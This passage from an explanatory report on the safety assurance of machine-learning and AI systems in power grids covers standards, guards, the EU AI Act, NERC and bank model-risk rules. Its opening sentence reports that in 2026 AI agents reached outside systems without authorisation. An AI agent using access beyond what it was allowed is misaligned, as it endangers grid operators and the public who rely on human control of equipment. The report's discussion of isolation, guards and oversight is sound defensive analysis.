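A utility should not rely on an instruction to keep an agent away from control equipment that its account or network connection would allow it to reach, because in 2026 agents run by AI developers reached outside systems without authorisation. If the agent only gives advice, it can work from a copy of the grid's measurements on a separate network, with no account that can send commands. *Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl* (Geller, 2026) reports that three-quarters of organisations say they do not fully oversee the activity of accounts belonging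 to agents and other AI tools, though this figure is for organisations in general, not utilities specifically.

### The October 2026 assurance agenda

Zheng and colleagues' research agenda, published in October 2026, treats the foundation model as an assistant to the people and software that build and run a system. The model may help describe the system's surroundings, draft specifications or suggest plans, but it does not control equipment directly. Developers then test the whole system in many scenarios and prove properties of the parts that are simple enough for formal methods. While the system runs, a Simplex design enforces the limits. Developers extend the proofs to cover failures found in testing, and use the proofs to help decide where to test.

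The agenda calls for an explicit "symbolic world model" that lists objects, their positions and their relations. Grid operators already have something close to this in their network models, which list every line, node and generator, whereas a car has to build the description from camera images. In the earlier example of a request to an agent, the language model could translate the operator's sentence into a structured study with a line number, a set of limits and a list of checks. Ordinary software could then confirm that the line exists and the checks are complete before the calculation starts.

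Each learned part would also have a contract stating the conditions it assumes and what its output should satisfy under them. A contract for a model similar to GENCO, based on the ranges in GENCO's training data, might assume that at most one line is out of service, each line's electrical properties are within 20% of their usual values, and total load is no more than about 1.25 times normal. Software can check these assumptions before each use. If any of them is not met, the model should return "unknown", and the operator can use a conventional solver instead. This would have prevented some of the silent failures that Jolotia and Pareek found.

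Such a contract would not have prevented every failure. One grid that LUMINA had not trained on was within the range of its training grids on all five properties that Jolotia and Pareek measured, including size and the number of loops. LUMINA's error there was still 17 times that of the DC approximation, and a power-flow solver converged on only 22% of its answers. A contract based on those five properties would have allowed the model to run on this grid. Developers therefore also have to test each model on the network where they intend to use it, and run an exact calculation on its answer before the answer reaches the equipment.

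Zheng and colleagues list several unsolved problems. The description of the system may not match reality, as when relay settings in Spain differed from the requirements. Developers need a way to renew the evidence each time they update a model, and a way to combine different kinds of evidence into one conclusion. For example, an engineer might have a proof that an agent can't send a command outside stated limits, a test in which it chose the right tool 84% of the time, and a trial in which operators rejected half of its bad recommendations. There is no agreed method for turning these into a failure rate for the control room.

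## What regulators and assessors now ask for

Regulators and assessors already have to decide which learned systems may run, although engineers have not yet agreed how to combine the evidence about them. Most of the standards they use date from when people wrote all the software. Some newer AI rules only require a company to list and describe its models, not to provide evidence that they are safe.

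### Why older standards fit poorly

Under standards such as DO-178C, which covers aircraft software, developers trace each requirement to the code that meets it and to a test. They also trace each piece of code back to a requirement, to find functions nobody asked for. One requirement for the street battery was an alarm when two voltage sensors differ by more than 0.01. A reviewer can point to the lines that raise it, and a programmer can delete them if the utility drops the requirement.

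Reviewers cannot assign a trained weight to a single requirement. A weight of −0.38 in the middle of a network may affect the charging rate in almost every situation, and so contribute to every requirement. Coverage testing, in which developers confirm that their tests have run every branch of the code, also becomes uninformative. The code that runs a network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, so a few inputs exercise all of it, even if the weights are random.

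The National Academies conclude that much of what engineers know about safeguarding software does not carry over to machine learning, which is not "specification driven". They compare a 5% error rate, excellent on the ImageNet photograph benchmark, with the failure rates below one in a billion that critical subsystems can reach. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is for mislabelled photographs and the second is for failures of a whole subsystem, which may keep working despite many such errors. But the figures differ by a factor of 50 million, and the National Academies think statistical learning alone can't close that gap.

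Engineers disagree about how far IEC 61508 rules out AI. Volkova, Anapyanova and colleagues (2024), in *Being Accountable is Smart*, cite a paper claiming that the standard generally recommends against AI in critical infrastructure. They argue that it discourages only particular uses in safety-related functions. The wording supports them, because the standard's table of software techniques marks AI for fault correction as not recommended at SIL 2 and above but does not mention other uses of trained models.

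ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, fits learned components better because it covers harm from a system that works as designed but meets a situation it can't handle. In a drone-racing example from the National Academies, a controller trained by reinforcement learning beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily beat it after the track changed slightly. No part of the drone had failed, so an analysis of component faults would not have predicted the defeat.

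### How TR 5469 sorts AI by its role

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC addressed the problem in *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI that helps engineers design a safety function. It divides these uses into levels, shown here with examples from a grid.

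| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can decide what it does | A trained relay that decides when to disconnect a line |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but can't decide what it does | A model that checks whether a relay's sensor is drifting |
| B1 and B2 | Used only during development (divided in the same way as A1 and A2) | A model that proposes relay settings |
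| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A trained battery controller on a street with an overvoltage relay |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it | A billing chatbot on a separate network |

Level C is easy to overlook because the relay itself is conventional. Suppose the relay fails to act once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the battery's written rule lets the voltage get too high once in five years, the relay should fail to protect the street about once in 5,000 years. If a trained controller lets the voltage get too high once a month, the same relay should fail to protect the street about once in 83 years.

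The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. They are insufficient for Class II, but engineers can identify other methods to compensate. For Class III, nobody can identify such methods. A small network with proven output limits might qualify for Class II, while a large language model used to decide when to disconnect a line would be very hard to justify.

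ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, TR 5469, is a technical report, which gives information but can't set requirements, so no supplier can claim to comply with it. It is due to become a technical specification, TS 22440, which can set them. The first part, on requirements, was registered as a project in May 2024. The third, on examples, was still a committee draft when voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026. BSI, the British standards body, describes a scope that covers the same three kinds of use.

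### Whether to trust the operator, the boundary or the model

The most cautious view is that a model should advise and a person should act. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the first usable guidance on safety-related machine learning from EASA, the European aviation regulator, was for Level 1, in which the system assists a human. The organisers of the French grid competitions also wanted an assistant.

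The best argument for advisory use is that operators have information missing from the model's inputs, such as that a repair crew is working on a line. A utility can also compare the model's recommendations with what its operators did, to collect evidence about the model before any of its errors affect the grid. The arrangement fails when operators have no time to judge the recommendations, or when they accept them without question.

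In *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, computer scientists who specialise in critical systems, argue that engineers can rely on a critical component only if they understand nearly everything it might do, which is infeasible for a trained network. They would instead let the network act but have simpler conventional components guard it, so that safety depends on the network as little as possible. Simplex and safety filters are designs of this kind.

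Adding a guard is attractive because it makes a very low rate of dangerous actions easier to demonstrate. Suppose a network proposes a dangerous action once a year and its guard misses one dangerous action in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a dangerous action gets through about once in 1,000 years, or roughly 10⁻⁷ times per hour. Nobody could demonstrate that rate by testing the network alone, but a few years of records would support the figure for the network, and about 3,000 tests without a miss would support the one for the guard.

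The guard's independence is often the weak point. If one dangerous proposal in 20 comes from a faulty voltage sensor that the guard also reads, the guard will miss all of those proposals, and a dangerous action will get through about once in 20 years. The guard therefore needs its own sensor. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the problem is harder when a guard needs machine learning to perceive its surroundings, as in a self-driving car. Grids are easier because an ordinary meter can measure voltage.

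Other researchers want evidence about the learned component itself. The best-known method is AMLAS, from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a set of safety-case patterns and a process for producing the evidence. A utility could apply its six stages to a model like Chubu's, which imitates calculated voltage settings, roughly as follows.

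1. Define what the model does in the wider system and which hazards it could contribute to.
2. Turn the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model, such as a maximum error in any voltage setting while one line is out of service.
3. Show that the data cover those conditions, including enough line outages.
4. Record how the developers chose and trained the model.
5. Test the model against its requirements on data that the developers did not use.
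6. Install the model and check that the whole system still meets its safety requirements.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applied AMLAS to a pedestrian detector for an emergency braking system. AMLAS produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, and the researchers published the complete safety case. The braking system was a demonstrator that ran in a simulator under narrowly defined conditions, so the example shows that a team can carry out the method but gives little evidence of how safe a car with this system would be on a road.

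The best argument for this approach is that a guard stops only the actions its designers thought to forbid. It would let a battery controller discharge at 1.02 on a bright morning, even if the network had misread the weather and the battery needed to keep its free capacity. Evidence about the model could reveal that weakness in the network. The approach also works where no simple guard exists.

Its evidence still consists largely of tests, which can't establish very low failure rates. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* also notes that AMLAS was designed for supervised learning on a fixed dataset. Chubu's model was trained that way, but the agents in Jiangsu learned by trial and error. In 2025 researchers proposed AMLAS-RL, an extension for reinforcement learning.

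Whichever approach a utility takes, it has to argue that its evidence is sufficient, and an assessor has to look for reasons the argument might fail. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls these reasons defeaters. For example, a record of the network discharging the battery at 1.05 would contradict a claim that it never does so. If the tests turned out to include no street with electric cars, the claim might still be true but would be badly supported. The paper recommends searching systematically for both kinds of defeater, partly because people who build a safety case tend to notice evidence in its favour.

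### What the evidence for grids lacks

Most grid studies supply little of this evidence. Xie finds that many of them report accuracy, cost savings or how closely a controller follows a target, without working out what the model's errors would do to the grid. A 2% forecast error may be harmless on one day and exhaust the reserve on another. Xie also finds that researchers seldom connect verification methods and fallback controllers to the security checks that control rooms already use. Studies often recommend human oversight without specifying when an operator should intervene or how to return to the previous version.

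This is a narrative review, so Xie chose and interpreted the studies by judgement and did not count how many had each fault. But the experiments on Grid Mind, Grid2Op and grid foundation models had several of the same weaknesses.

Before a model is used in a control room, Xie wants stress tests on difficult scenarios, tests in which the model's actions change its next inputs, a defined fallback, and an auditable procedure for human supervision. The general frameworks help with management, but Xie considers them poorly matched to a grid, where engineers may have only milliseconds to check a decision. They also have few links to the engineering standards for relays and substation communication.

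A proposal from CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, is closer to what a utility could use. Vogt, Brosinsky and colleagues (2026), whose employers include Siemens, Hitachi Energy and a German grid company, divide the work into requirements, offline development and supervised operation on the live grid. A project must meet each stage's criteria before moving to the next.

The case study is a model that calculates protection settings. This is a sensible place to begin, because the relay that uses the settings stays conventional and an engineer can check each setting with a fault calculation before loading it. Mistakes can still be serious, since unsuitable relay settings contributed to the Iberian blackout. The process ends with supervised operation, so a utility would need further criteria to remove the supervisor.

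The shortage of evidence also has a cultural cause, according to the National Academies' main finding. People who build machine-learning systems and people who assure critical systems have different methods, standards and habits, and rarely work together. The machine-learning community tends to look for models that work in as many environments as possible, while a safety case depends on stating which environments the system is meant for.

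### The EU AI Act's rule for electricity

The European Union's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. An AI system used in electricity supply is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in managing or operating that supply. The provider must assess the system before it goes on the market, keep automatic records of its operation, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. For critical infrastructure, the provider makes this assessment without an outside body.

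The dispute is over what counts as a safety component. The Act's introductory text describes these as components that directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres.

Volkova and colleagues object that safety and normal operation are often inseparable on a grid. A grid needs voltage and frequency control to function, so an AI system that provides this control might fall outside the definition, even though its failure could cause a blackout. On the street, a trained detector that watched for excess voltage would probably be high-risk, but the trained network that set the battery's charging rate might not be. Volkova and colleagues propose extra rules for the electricity sector to close this gap.

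The Act's articles, as adopted in 2024, define a safety component more broadly than its introductory text does. They include any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property, so a voltage controller could qualify even though the grid needs it to function. The introductory text helps courts interpret the articles but can't override them. A provider that wanted to avoid the duties would still rely on the introductory text, and no court has yet settled the question.

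Law firms' summaries suggest that the European Commission's draft guidance, published in May 2026, takes a restrictive view of which AI systems are high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the infrastructure category "a narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions together, the first being that it is intended as a safety component. William Fry reports that the Commission resisted pressure to interpret the high-risk class broadly. This makes it more likely that some grid controllers will fall outside that class. But the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

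According to Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft makes a system's intended purpose decisive, and a system can be high-risk, and therefore subject to the duties, even if a person stays in charge. The Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions, for instance because they do only preparatory work. A provider could hardly claim this exemption for an assistant meant to recommend switching actions in an emergency.

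These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Mondaq reports that the EU agreed in May to move the date for critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review. Until the new date, a European utility that installs a learned voltage controller does not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements, but its existing duties to run the grid securely still apply.

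### North American practice

Grid operators in the United States and much of Canada must follow reliability standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). These mostly specify what an operator must achieve and leave the choice of software open. For example, a transmission operator must assess the state of its grid, including what would happen after a fault, at least every 30 minutes. It must also staff its control room with NERC-certified people. A utility may use a trained model to help with the assessment, but it remains responsible if the model misses an overload.

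This approach worked for hand-written software because the operator could usually explain how the program reached its result. The two requirements do not oblige the operator to find out how a trained model behaves on a changed network, where LUMINA and GENCO did badly. NERC has published a white paper on AI in real-time operations, but its advice is not binding.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, issued more specific advice in December 2025 with agencies from Australia and other countries. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* covers the computers that run physical equipment. It recommends that operators first consider whether they need AI for the task, test it before use, keep people responsible for decisions and plan for its failure. It also advises against letting language models make safety decisions. The advice is voluntary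 and mainly about security, so it gives assessors no standard for how much testing is enough.

NERC's standards apply mainly to the high-voltage grid, so state regulators oversee much of the equipment nearer to customers. On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI systems by 16 November. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the utilities must also disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) adds that utilities will report twice a year and the commission will use the results to decide what regulation is needed.

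The order defines an AI system as one that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A literal reading includes optimal power flow, which is a written rule. The inventories could therefore mix customer-service chatbots and ordinary optimisation programs with the few models that affect the grid directly. For safety, the most useful entry would state whether the model's output reaches equipment without a person's approval and, if so, what limits it.

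The known uses in New York are mostly modest. They include predicting outages, inspecting equipment and analysing drone images of trees near power lines. National Grid also uses a system to find spare capacity for large new customers.

Connecticut may conduct a similar review. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general and consumer counsel have petitioned its regulator for one. They want to know what each AI system does, how people oversee it and which outside companies supply it. The attorney general said that utilities in the state use AI, but that the extent is not public. An inventory is a reasonable first step, because regulators can hardly assess the safety of systems they don't know about, but it would not show that any of the systems is safe.

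### Model-risk management in banks

American banks have had to keep such inventories for much longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another banking regulator, the OCC, issued guidance usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It covered any quantitative method that turns data into estimates, whether a person wrote the formula or a program learned it.

Suppose a bank wants to use a deep-hedging policy to decide how many shares to hold against the options it has sold. Under the 2011 guidance, it would first enter the policy in an inventory, with its purpose, limitations and the people responsible for it. Staff who had not built the policy would then validate it by examining whether its design made sense, which market conditions its training had covered, and how its results compared with those of a simpler method such as the delta rule. They would need enough authority for the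 bank to act on their objections.

The bank would keep monitoring the policy after approval. It would compare the hedging losses with those the developers had predicted, and investigate if the losses fell outside the expected range. It would also review the policy, usually at least once a year.

This is more demanding than anything in New York's order, but it has a different purpose. A bank may accept a model with known errors if it restricts the model's use or sets money aside to cover the losses. Grid operators can also use an inventory and independent validators, but they have no equivalent of the money set aside.

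On 17 April 2026 the banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Its approach is risk-based, so banks should examine more important models more closely. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which joined in the guidance, said that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). KPMG explains that supervisors can still object if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

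The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, according to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak. It therefore covers a neural network that forecasts returns but not a language model that places trades, although the language model's behaviour is harder to validate. The regulators planned to ask banks and others for information about generative and agentic AI. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned in July, and noted that countries' approaches were diverging.

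None of this guidance was written for independent investment firms. Two Sigma, for example, is not a bank, and the SEC acted against it under securities law after an employee changed its models' parameters.

### When a model is retrained

The rules differ most in what they require for retraining, partly because few were written for software that changes every week.

| Rule | What it requires after a change | Difficulty with a retrained model |
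|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Engineers identify the parts that the change affects and verify them again | Every weight may have changed, so they can't limit the work to a few parts |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The provider repeats the assessment after a substantial modification, unless it planned and documented the change in the first assessment | Someone has to decide how wide a range of future versions the first assessment can cover |
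| NERC's security standard CIP-010-4 | Staff authorise and document software changes, and test them first on the most critical systems | The tests concern security controls, so a model can pass and still choose bad actions |
| New York's order | The utility reports on its AI twice a year | A model replaced twice a week would go through about 52 versions between reports |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | Independent staff validate material changes | The bank decides which changes are material |
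| EU rules on algorithmic trading | The firm tests a substantial update, and a designated person authorises it | The firm decides which updates are substantial |

An assessor also has to decide how much the old version's test results count in favour of the new one. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how well a piece of evidence e separates a claim c from its opposite, and describe a measure that Kemeny and Oppenheim proposed:

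[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true. The result is zero if the evidence is equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and approaches one if the evidence would be very unlikely were the claim false.

Suppose the utility claims that the street battery's retrained network never discharges the battery when the voltage is above 1.03, and its evidence is the previous version's perfect score in 5,000 tests. If retraining could have changed the network in any way, that score is equally likely whether the new version is safe or not, so the measure is zero. The old results give some support if the utility can show that the two versions behave alike. If the utility instead repeats the tests on the new version, a safe network might have a 99% chance of passing and an unsafe one a 30% chance, which gives a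 measure of 0.69/1.29, or about 0.53. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers on these judgements, but it is useful even without numbers to ask whether the evidence is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

Full revalidation can't keep up with frequent retraining. If independent staff need four weeks for each version, they can examine 13 versions a year, while the software in Jiangsu would replace its agent 104 times a year. The operator could retrain less often, or ask the assessor to approve the retraining procedure once, including the data it may use, the tests each version must pass and the limits on how each version's behaviour may change.

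Approving a retraining procedure means accepting its error rate over many versions. Suppose one retrained version in 100 is dangerous and the automatic tests catch 95% of these. With 104 versions a year, a dangerous one goes into use about once in 19 years. If the tests catch only half, this happens about once in two years. The assessor therefore needs evidence about the tests as well as the model, for example from deliberately training faulty versions and counting how many the tests reject.
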